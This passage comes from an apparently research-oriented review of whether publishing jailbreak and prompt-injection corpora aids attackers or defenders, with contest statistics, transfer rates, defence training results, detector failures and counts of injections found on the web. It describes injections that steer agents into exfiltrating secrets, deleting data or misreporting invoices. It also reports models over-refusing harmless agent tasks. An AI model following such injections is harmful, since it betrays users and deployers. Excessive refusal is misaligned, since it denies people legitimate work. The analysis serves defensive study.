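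The estimate assumes that the attacker faces the same scenario as the original participant, with no filters. It also relies on a single run of each attack, and an attack that succeeds once can fail the next time. Even in the most resistant model families, some successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The same uncertainty applies to the 95 Qwen attacks that Gray Swan published because they had failed on every closed model. An attack that works on a model one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing a single test.

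### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had held a larger contest in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants successfully attacked every model in every type of test. The most resistant model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, which Gray Swan scored at 1.47%.

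This contest included jailbreaks as well as indirect prompt injections. The injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and the direct attacks in 5.7%, though a session may contain several attempts. About 3.4% of all attack attempts succeeded in 2025, compared with 3.2% in the later contest. The later contest used different models and scenarios and required attackers to hide what they had done, so the similar rates do not show that models had failed to improve.

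In both contests, attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. Zou and colleagues published these results as a colour-coded chart without a summary number, but Andy Zou said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks work on other models. One reusable attack succeeded on 58% of the test behaviours against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from another developer.

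Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack caused a violation in 20–60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour raised this to nearly 100% for most models. These high rates are partly a result of how the attacks were selected, because the set includes up to five that had already succeeded against each original model on each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are a better test because they were not in the contest. The attacks worked on them too, so attacks collected in one month could break models that the participants had never seen.

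The value of a library also depends on how many attacks someone can try. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower 63% suggests that the model resists attacks almost completely on some tasks and fails repeatedly on others. A large library still gives an attacker a far better chance than a single string does, but the returns diminish as the library grows.

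### Old attacks on newer models

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (October 2025), Rall, Bauer and colleagues tried 89 known attack templates on 28 models, using 12 versions of each template, for a total of 1,068 attacks per model. They targeted an agent that could search the web and read a company's private files. An attack succeeded if a web page made the agent send a secret to an outsider.

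In Rall and colleagues' tests of 28 models, Grok 4 revealed the secret 72.4% of the time and the largest Qwen3 model 28.3%. Half of the models revealed it in fewer than 2% of tests, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-nano, never did. Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023, so old attacks can stay dangerous for years, but only on some models. A model's age poorly predicted whether it was vulnerable. The older Claude 3 Haiku, for example, revealed the secret in only 6% of tests. One well-known way of disguising instructions had worked well in earlier research but now failed even on small models.

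Nobody had run the same test in 2023, so these results show which attacks still worked but not how many had stopped working. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, came closer to measuring this by testing 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, arranged by release date. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, particularly within each family, but the researchers did not calculate a rate of decline.

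They also showed why comparing a new result with an old published one can mislead. They applied eight existing scoring methods to 330 human-labelled responses, and the methods agreed with the labels between 29% and 81% of the time. Some jailbreaks did much worse under their stricter scoring than in the original papers, because the model had appeared to comply but had not answered the harmful question. A reader could mistake such a drop for an attack becoming less effective over time, when it had never worked as well as its inventors thought.

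Newer models are not always more resistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on the same two kinds of jailbreak. The newest, Fable 5.1, was the least resistant, with an attack success rate of 8.19%, while Fable 5 was the most resistant, at 2.72%.

Publishing a program that generates attacks is likely to help attackers for longer than publishing the attacks themselves, because a developer can train a model to refuse a particular string, but the program can generate another. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt jailbreaks on ten models, 20 of the jailbreaks succeeded at least half the time on at least six of them. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested a published method that adjusts its approach as a conversation goes on. The method succeeded in 83.9% of 1,000 tests on ten models newer than those in the original work.

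### Why there is no decay rate

None of these studies measured how quickly a fixed set of attacks stops working. That would require running the same strings under the same conditions on each new version of a model and scoring them all in the same way. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) instead used votes that users of a public jailbreak website cast in 2023 and 2024 on whether each jailbreak still worked. But the site listed the most popular jailbreaks first, so a jailbreak's vote total also reflected how many people had seen it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, warns that newer models may resist the several-year-old attacks it contains, but does not estimate how many.

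The closest thing to a measurement of how long attacks keep working comes from the Gray Swan transfer test, which included two successive Google models. The same 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The first figure includes 344 attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. But even if all 344 worked again, the others succeeded about 37% of the time, so the number of working attacks fell by more than half in one generation. This compares only two models from one developer, which is too little to establish a general rate.

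Stored attacks can also fail even if the model hasn't changed. Many models receive the current date in their system prompt, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested what happens when only that date changes. It started with 786 jailbreaks that had worked on a small Llama model. All of them worked again with the original date, but only between 67.9% and 84.9% worked with eight other plausible dates. A researcher who repeated the attacks a month later without fixing the date could see up to a third of them fail and wrongly conclude that they had become outdated.

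The same result means a failed attack may be worth trying again. More than half of the 786 jailbreaks failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A defender who tests a library once and sees most of the attacks fail could therefore be overconfident.

An attack can also remain useful for as long as anyone runs a model it works on. A deployer can keep using an old model after its developer has released a more resistant one, and the release of Gemini 3 Pro did not protect agents that still ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer of a closed model can eventually switch it off, but nobody can withdraw the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

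## Tests of what defenders gain from replaying known attacks

Defenders can replay stored attacks as easily as attackers can, and even some attacks that no longer work are useful to them. Researchers can use a library of attacks to compare results across studies, check whether old weaknesses have returned, and train defences. Others can also reuse the library in ways its creators never planned. Some of these benefits don't require publication, because many defenders could get the attacks privately.

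### Comparing results

In early 2024, readers could learn little about a jailbreak's strength from its published success rate. Many researchers had withheld their attack strings or code, or had tested commercial models that companies kept changing, so nobody could repeat their work. They also disagreed about what counted as a success. *JailbreakBench* was an attempt to fix these problems. It compared six automatic judges with human experts on 300 examples. The best judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, but one that looked for set phrases agreed only 56% of the time and labelled 64.2% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks. Two teams using different judges could therefore have given the same attack very different scores.

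The benchmark fixed the list of harmful requests, the settings and the judge, and stored the attack strings. One well-known automated attack then scored somewhat lower than in earlier papers, which the creators attributed mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama 2 completely resisted two of the four attacks tested, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

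A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same attacks, but those attacks don't have to be public. A trusted organisation could run a private collection on every model and publish the scores, which would also stop developers from training on the test. Outsiders would then have to trust the scoring, and they might not want to, given the disagreement among judges. For attacks on agents, outsiders may be able to check a verdict from a record of what the agent did, without seeing the attack string.

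### Checking that old weaknesses stay fixed

Software companies often keep a test for each bug they fix and rerun all the tests before a release. This practice, called regression testing, catches updates that undo an earlier fix. AI developers have reason to do the same, since a newer model can be weaker than the one it replaces. Fable 5.1, for example, was weaker against jailbreaks than its predecessor.

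Suppose a company runs an email assistant and has stored 1,000 attacks that once worked on it. Before updating the assistant, the company replays every attack and records which ones succeed. After the update, it replays them under the same settings, including the date in the system prompt, because the date alone can change the outcome. It also replays them on an old, unprotected copy. If they fail there too, something is wrong with the test. Finally, it gives the assistant some ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refused everything would also pass the attack test.

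If 12 attacks succeed after the update and 11 of them use the same technique, the company knows which technique to investigate. If none succeeds, no old weakness has obviously returned, but that conclusion is unreliable if the company ran each attack only once. Suppose ten of the stored attacks still work one time in ten. If the company runs each of them once, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it runs each five times, the chance that every run fails is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

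Zero successes imply much less about new attacks. If the 1,000 were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, the company could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below p, where

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

An attacker who sent 10,000 emails could still succeed 30 times at that rate. The effective sample may also be smaller than 1,000. If the strings are rewordings of 12 techniques, and each technique either works or fails as a whole, the company has run only 12 tests, so the exponent becomes 12 and p rises to about 22%.

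In practice, the company has already defended against the stored attacks and attackers will look for others, so the stored attacks are not a random sample. However many old attacks fail, the result can't put an upper limit on how often someone who keeps searching for a new one will succeed.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that when OpenAI replayed human-written attacks from the later Gray Swan contest on GPT-5.6, all of them failed. OpenAI then used GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections, to write new attacks for scenarios from the same contest, and some of these worked, though fewer than 4%. GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks by GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. The failure of the old attacks would also mean little if they were the 95 that Gray Swan published, which had already failed on every closed model.

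Regression testing depends less on publication than the other uses do. A developer can store the attacks that people report to it privately, and those are the most useful ones because they worked on its own system, whereas attacks on other models may never have. A small deployer depends more on publication, because the developer may change the underlying model at any time and the deployer may have no attacks of its own to test the new version with. Someone could give it a library privately, but only if they knew the deployer existed.

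### Training defences on collected attacks

Training on known attacks can improve a defence, whereas replaying them only measures it. In the attacker model, an improvement raises θ, the share of attempts that fail. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how few examples a defender needs. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model then tried 1,000 times per technique to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The most effective defence used these jailbreaks to retrain a filter that screens users' messages.

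Averaged over three models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the same techniques more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of modified versions it had not seen more than 15-fold. Most of this reduction depended on the machine-written variations. Without them, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used them all.

The filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before, but the increase may be larger for messages from other sources, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the new filter. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly is not enough where a single successful attack could do great harm, since the defender has to see an attack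 before learning from it.

If one example is enough to block most attacks that use a technique, a private report can give a developer much of what a published library would. Thousands of further variations add less, because a model can write them.

Recent work on agents is more favourable to large collections, provided the attacks are strong. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier one that trains a model on simple injections written to a fixed pattern. For each training example, one model proposed eight injections and another scored the results, over 30 rounds. They trained on the best of the 240 attempts.

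| Model and test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, up to 800 adaptive attempts per task | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, up to 800 adaptive attempts per AgentDojo task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two defences of Llama look almost equally good when tested on fixed attacks. But one fails on most tasks when the attacker can adapt, while the other fails on about one in eight.

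The improvement came from both stronger training attacks and a new training method. Meta-SecAlign's method discourages the model from straying far from the undefended model's response to an injected document, and that response often obeys the injection. Chen and colleagues instead used the undefended model's response to the same document without the injection. On Llama, stronger training attacks alone reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new method reduced it to 12.3%.

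The results for Qwen come closer to showing how useful a published collection is, because Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had optimised against Llama instead of generating new ones. They have since published those attacks. With Meta-SecAlign's training method, the attacks reduced adaptive success from 93.7% to 60.9% on a test of instruction following, and with the new method it fell to 13.3%. Chen and colleagues also changed the training data for a separate defence, SecOPD, replacing only the injections. Adaptive success fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and success on a fixed set of difficult agent tasks fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. General ability hardly changed in any of these tests.

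Reusing the attacks also saved computing time. Training Llama while generating attacks took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Training the much larger Qwen model on the stored attacks took seven hours on eight, which a university group could afford.

The defence requires agent software that marks which text the model should trust, and Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on models with reasoning mode turned off. Most of the people who evaluated it also built it. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

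Training data of this kind need not contain dangerous goals, because the model learns to ignore instructions that arrive in the wrong place, whatever they ask for. Chen and colleagues took their injected instructions from a general collection of requests, and one of them asks only for an anagram. An attacker could still reuse the persuasive wording with a different goal, so publishing such data is safer than publishing attacks with dangerous goals but still carries some risk.

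Large developers have less need for other people's attack collections. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to small sets of attacks, learning to resist the patterns in the set but staying vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defending models that improved at the same time, using about as much computing power as one of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the resulting attacks, and it resisted 95.9% of one difficult kind of injection, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in other ways, so the new attacks may not explain the whole improvement. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes training on automatically generated attacks as common in industry, because people can't write enough by hand.

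The developers with the most users may therefore gain the least from a published training set. Academics and smaller developers gain more, but many of them could get it by applying for access. Chen and colleagues suggest restricting the tools that generate attacks, so that authorised defenders have stronger generators than attackers can use. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help build injections. Defenders would have only a partial advantage, though, while capable models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 still help anyone who asks.

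### What better blocking costs users

A filter can learn to associate attacks with their vocabulary and then block people who are only discussing security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a detector that had an F1 score of 0.988 (F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). The same detector raised false alarms on 31.4% of harmless security-related texts from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* deliberately used difficult texts for this test and warns against treating the figure as a forecast for ordinary traffic.

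A defence can disrupt an agent's ordinary work much less when it judges what the agent does instead of what it reads. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) had a language model approve or deny the operations that a coding agent's tools tried to carry out on the computer. The attack success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before, though each took 47 seconds longer on average.

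Models can also become overcautious. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in one agent test, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attributed much of its lower score to excessive refusals. A library that contains only attacks would reward such refusals. To be useful for training or testing, it needs harmless material that resembles an attack, and publishing that material would barely help attackers.

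### Reuse by other researchers

Within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, other groups were using its attacks, judge or list of requests, and its creators say the users included Google's Gemini 1.5 team. Two years later, researchers were still using it to train and test detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) explains that public attacks make results easier to compare with earlier work, and that researchers who write their own attacks may build in their assumptions about how attackers phrase things.

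People often reuse only part of an attack collection. Joos and Pradel, for example, needed a varied list of harmful outcomes more than existing attack strings. They took 85 goals based on RedCode-Exec, a public set of dangerous tasks for coding agents, and combined each with four ways of reaching the agent, such as a prompt injection or a malicious tool, to produce 340 attacks.

Reusing a published corpus can also expose its faults. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) used 12 families of jailbreaks from an earlier release and found that the strings in one family all contained the same harmful request with different endings. A detector could have scored well on that family by recognising the request. *Beyond AUROC* replaced the family with one that combined the original endings with 850 different requests.

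Public collections matter most to people whom nobody would think to offer private access. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Munirathinam, an independent researcher, tested an open source detector on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that had played no part in its design. The detector's basic pattern-matching rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler injections. The same weakness appeared in all three collections, so it was unlikely to be a quirk of one. Private sharing among large developers would not have helped an independent researcher run this test, but an application process might have, if it accepted people without an institutional affiliation.

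Of the four benefits, reuse most plausibly requires public release, because nobody can list future users in advance. But the argument is stronger for goals, environments and harmless examples than for complete working attacks.

### False assurance

The main objection to replaying known attacks is that defenders may mistake a good score for security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences with near-zero failure rates on fixed attacks often collapsed when attackers adapted to them.

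Small tests of single detectors show the same pattern. One of Munirathinam's detectors adapts a method for comparing gene sequences to recognise reworded attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its word tables adjusted the attacks. Another detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score on the synthetic documents released with it and a score of zero on 50 new business documents. Combining detectors helped in a partial test, where the full set caught all 20 adapted attacks and the style detector alone caught nothing.

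Detectors can also score well by learning to recognise the dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. The usual test takes its training and test examples from the same collections. A harder one leaves one collection out of training and checks the detector on it. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in the usual test. A separate program identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector could partly rely on cues, such as formatting, that are common in the attack collections.

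Test data sometimes also appears in the training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures this overlap for prompt injection detectors. Its criticism does not apply to defences that work without recognising an injection, such as keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans the agent's actions.

A high overall score may also come from catching attacks that would have failed anyway. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods that look for signs of injection inside a model. On the same scale of 50 to 100, one method scored 89.8 at separating failed attacks on a Qwen model from harmless text, but only 63.7 for successful attacks. Another scored 69.1 for failed attacks and 94.9 for successful ones. Since most of LLMail-Inject's samples failed, a detector could score very well on the whole collection while missing most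 of the successful attacks. Testers can avoid this by scoring successful attacks separately, which LLMail-Inject's records allow.

### Attacks the benchmarks leave out

Even a defence that wasn't fitted to a benchmark can look safe on it because the benchmark omits the attacks that would break the defence. Chang and colleagues sorted nine collections by nine yes-or-no properties and checked which answers occurred together. Of the 144 possible combinations of two answers, 19 appeared in none of the collections. Most of the gaps were among unusual attacks, with 15 missing from the 36 combinations that pair two of the less common answers.

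They then tested whether such differences matter. They had a model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office workspace so that each applied only under a stated condition, concerned the subject of the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding any actions. For example, an injection could make an agent misreport the total on an invoice when the user asks about it. None of the 40 originals succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, but seven of the new versions (17.5%) did.

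| Defence | Success of original attacks | Success of new versions | User tasks completed during the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa, a trained detector | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove injections | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |

With 40 cases, the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% is two attacks, which could easily be chance. The differences in completed tasks are much larger. Someone who used only the original attacks to choose a defence would have seen no difference in security between these three defences, and no need for any of them.

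Chang and colleagues found most of these gaps because they could inspect the collections. The full dataset for one benchmark, AgentPI, was not public, so they had to rely on the description in its paper. Publishing a test therefore makes it easier to discover what the test leaves out, but also easier to train on it. One response is to publish part of a collection and keep the rest for testing. OpenAI did something similar internally when it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half.

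To get adaptive attacks, defenders need people or programs that keep trying to break their particular defence. Holding back old attacks does not produce adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues released a program that makes up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks for less than $200 in total. A small research group can use it to find out whether its defence works only on stored attacks, but attackers can run it too.

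## What is known about attackers using published AI attacks

Investigators can rarely tell whether a real attacker used a published library or program. The attacker may have copied a published attack, adapted one or thought of the attack independently. Publication contributes to misuse only if attackers copy or adapt, and showing that they did requires a close match in wording and evidence that the attack came after publication. Two people can think of the same short instruction separately, and some published attacks were in use before researchers collected them.

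### Public jailbreaks in chatbots

The clearest evidence of copying comes from *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's report on how government-backed hackers and propagandists used its Gemini chatbot. One heading describes their jailbreak attempts as "Basic and based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reports that Google saw only a "handful" of these attempts. In one, a sophisticated hacking group pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and added simple coding requests. Gemini wrote a program that converts data between formats, but refused to rewrite it in another programming language. Fortune (2025) also describes a group that tried several public jailbreaks to get code for an attack tool.

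The conversion program was worth very little, since almost any programmer could write one. Google's cases may overstate how much attackers rely on public prompts, because a company can recognise a public jailbreak more easily than a new one. They may also understate how often jailbreaks work, because a company may notice a refused request more easily than a successful one.

Attackers have also used a published program that targets AI systems. A later Google report lists publicly available malware containing prompts meant to mislead AI security tools, with the status "Observed in operations". The malware also lets attackers control a victim's computer remotely, so they had reason to use it even if the prompts did not work. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen the most capable hacking groups directly attack leading AI models or products in recent months.

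### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) repeats a report that the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The original source is *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

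Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said foreign operatives ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session, and that trainers supplied laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. The rival faction received training through other jihadist contacts. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, concluded that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

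These accounts do not establish that the trainers taught published jailbreaks. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, which anyone could do without a library of attacks. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, likewise argues that malicious users often need only ordinary conversation. The trainers may still have learned from public prompts. If so, publication helped people who would never have opened a code repository, and download counts would leave out nearly all of them.

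Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks, but do not trace where those jailbreaks came from. One of the two writers took part in research that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Criminals could do the same, so a jailbreak that looks new may consist entirely of published techniques.

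### Old prompts and new tools on forums

From July 2025 to July 2026, the security company Bitsight monitored discussion of jailbreaks on forums, GitHub, Telegram and other channels. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that prompts from 2023 were still circulating. One forum post had been advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak since that year. At first, people mostly copied prompts, many of which did not work. More recently, they have experimented with tools that retry failed attempts and test several models.

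Stevens gives no counts, and Bitsight sells threat monitoring, so it benefits when customers see a growing danger. A prompt that stays online for three years may no longer be in use, although Rall and colleagues' tests showed that some old prompts still work.

Shen and colleagues named their study of jailbreaks shared online after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the best-known early jailbreak. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since found DAN-style wording in prompt injections planted on web pages. The attackers seem to have adapted the style from chatbot jailbreaks, but it has been famous for so long that nobody could trace their use of it to a particular publication.

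If attackers are moving from copied prompts to automated tools, a corpus's replay script and success check may become more important to them than its attack strings.

### Injections planted on websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the largest count of prompt injections on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl web archive, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 31,206 matches. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, about eight pages per million contained an injection.

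| Purpose of the injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop it from collecting or reusing content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Get it to reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace its task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Make it run a harmful command (also counted in the first row) | 157 | 1% |
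| Steal secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes. Harmful commands and theft together account for about 1% of the injections. Adding promotion, some of it as mild as a request to praise a job candidate, raises the figure to about 11%. Khodayari and colleagues did not count pranks or tests separately. Website operators planted 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many seem to have wanted to keep AI data collectors away.

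The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models. Each model summarised the pages containing the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The test did not include agents with tools, which could do more damage when an injection succeeds.

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Some of this repetition isn't evidence of widespread copying, because four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one site, repeated across its pages. Another template appeared on 1,018 sites. Many site owners may have copied it, or one company may have set up all the sites the same way.

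Khodayari and colleagues found older archived copies of most of the Common Crawl pages, and about two-thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. Those injections can't have come from LLMail-Inject, because its contest had not yet begun. But the study can't show what share of attackers invent their own attacks. It searched for phrases taken from published research and known attacks, so it was bound to miss injections that resembled neither.

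*AI threats in the wild* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether attackers use published research. Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google searched Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to influence search results, instructions meant to deter AI agents, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. They did not find many advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale.

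That conclusion is incomplete because Common Crawl holds mostly static public pages, so a scan of it can't detect attacks sent to someone's email assistant. Google also searched for popular phrases and may have missed attacks that avoided them. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but published no totals, so the counts could be in the dozens or the thousands.

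Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) is more alarming. It describes 12 cases and concludes that criminals are actively using injections. Unit 42 classified 28.6% of the injections it detected as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 6.2% as attempts to make unauthorised payments. The paper does not say how many injections Unit 42 detected, and it gives two figures for the share aimed at getting past content moderation: 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

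Unit 42 and Google disagree partly because Unit 42 grouped injections by the action they were meant to cause, so it counted an instruction to delete a database as a critical threat. Google found similar instructions to delete files but thought most came from individual website owners who were experimenting or playing pranks.

At least one of Unit 42's cases was clearly criminal. A scam page selling glasses contained 24 injections meant to make AI systems approve its advertisement, and its author had labelled them by method. The labels suggest the author was working through a list of known techniques, which could have come from published research or an AI model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

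Other security companies have found malicious injections. Zscaler documented a payment scam and a fake cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Forcepoint found ten injections with goals such as fraud and stealing access keys, according to the magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. These cases confirm that criminals are trying injections but do not show that they needed published attacks.

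### Published attacks as training data

Published attacks can also reach attackers through AI models trained on them, as Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's adversary simulation team, warned in the company's essay. Fussell argues that defenders once had time to prepare while inexperienced attackers learned a published technique, and that AI models are removing this delay. Fussell expects experts to share their newest methods in private groups instead of publishing them, and accepts that this would hurt newcomers and security companies that rely on public research.

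The essay is based on professional experience and contains no measurements. A researcher could measure the effect by training two copies of a model, only one of them on the corpus, and asking both to write attacks on the same agents. If the copy trained on the corpus wrote attacks that succeeded more often, the difference in success rates would be an estimate of the corpus's effect. The researcher would also have to remove duplicates of the attacks from the rest of the training data, because popular attacks appear in many papers and repositories.

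In an experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a model wrote new attacks based on LLMail-Inject. This shows that a model can use published attacks when someone supplies them, but not how much it would retain from training on them. Such training could also help defenders, since a model trained on an attack may be better at recognising it. A researcher who later withdrew a corpus could not remove it from models already trained on it.

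### A decoy study that could detect copying

No study appears to track attacks on AI agents before and after the release of a corpus. The closest work uses decoys, as earlier studies of software attacks did. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four fake servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machines. Over 84 days, the servers recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. In about 79% of the interactions, the visitor was only looking for information about the server or its models.

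Visitors sent about 56,000 prompts, but only 19 tested whether a model would answer a harmful request. They tried 501 times to download models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse. Someone who can run such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, so a published jailbreak gives that person little. The same isn't true of published prompt injections, because the attacker has to defeat whatever model the victim uses.

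Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injections, but their decoys had no mailbox or web browser through which an outsider could plant one, so this reveals little about how common such injections are. Some visitors tried to exploit published flaws in Ollama, which are fairly easy to identify because each has a CVE number. Attack strings have no such numbers, so a study of whether attackers copy published ones would have to compare the text itself.

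Several months before releasing a new corpus, researchers running such a study could set up decoy agents with invented emails, files and accounts, and record every attack that arrived. They would randomly divide the corpus into two halves, keeping all versions of a technique together, then publish one half and withhold the other. They would also remove any attack already online. Recorded attacks that resembled the withheld half would show how much activity would have changed without publication.

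Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoys receive ten attacks resembling each half in the month before release. In a later month, they receive 60 that resemble the published half and 20 that resemble the withheld half. Attacks of both kinds would probably have doubled anyway, so the estimated effect of publication is

(60 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 40 extra attacks

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the increase at 50.

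The withheld half is a fair control only if defenders treat both halves alike. Researchers could give developers the entire corpus privately before the release, which would also avoid leaving users exposed for the sake of the experiment. Readers of the published half might still think of techniques in the withheld half, which would lead researchers to underestimate the effect of publication. Researchers would also miss attacks that a model had learned from the corpus but reworded beyond recognition.

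Security researchers and testing companies would probably run the published attacks too, and some of these harmless tests would reach the decoys. The study would need to separate them from real attacks, for example by checking whether an attack tried to send money or data to someone.

The hardest problem could be recording enough attacks. If each decoy received one relevant attack a year, researchers would need about 480 decoys to record 40 a month. Attackers may also learn to avoid the decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an automated attacker that identified open source decoys in 97% of cases when it had clues about what to look for, and 19% without them. The decoys would have to differ from one another, and their designs would have to stay private. Even then, they would attract mainly mass attacks, because someone targeting a particular company has no reason to write to an invented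 one.

Researchers could check whether attackers copied past releases by searching monthly web archives for strings from each corpus, before and after its publication. They would need similar unpublished attacks for comparison. Gray Swan's unpublished attacks could serve as a control for the 95 it released, although attackers have less reason to copy those 95 because they failed on every closed model.

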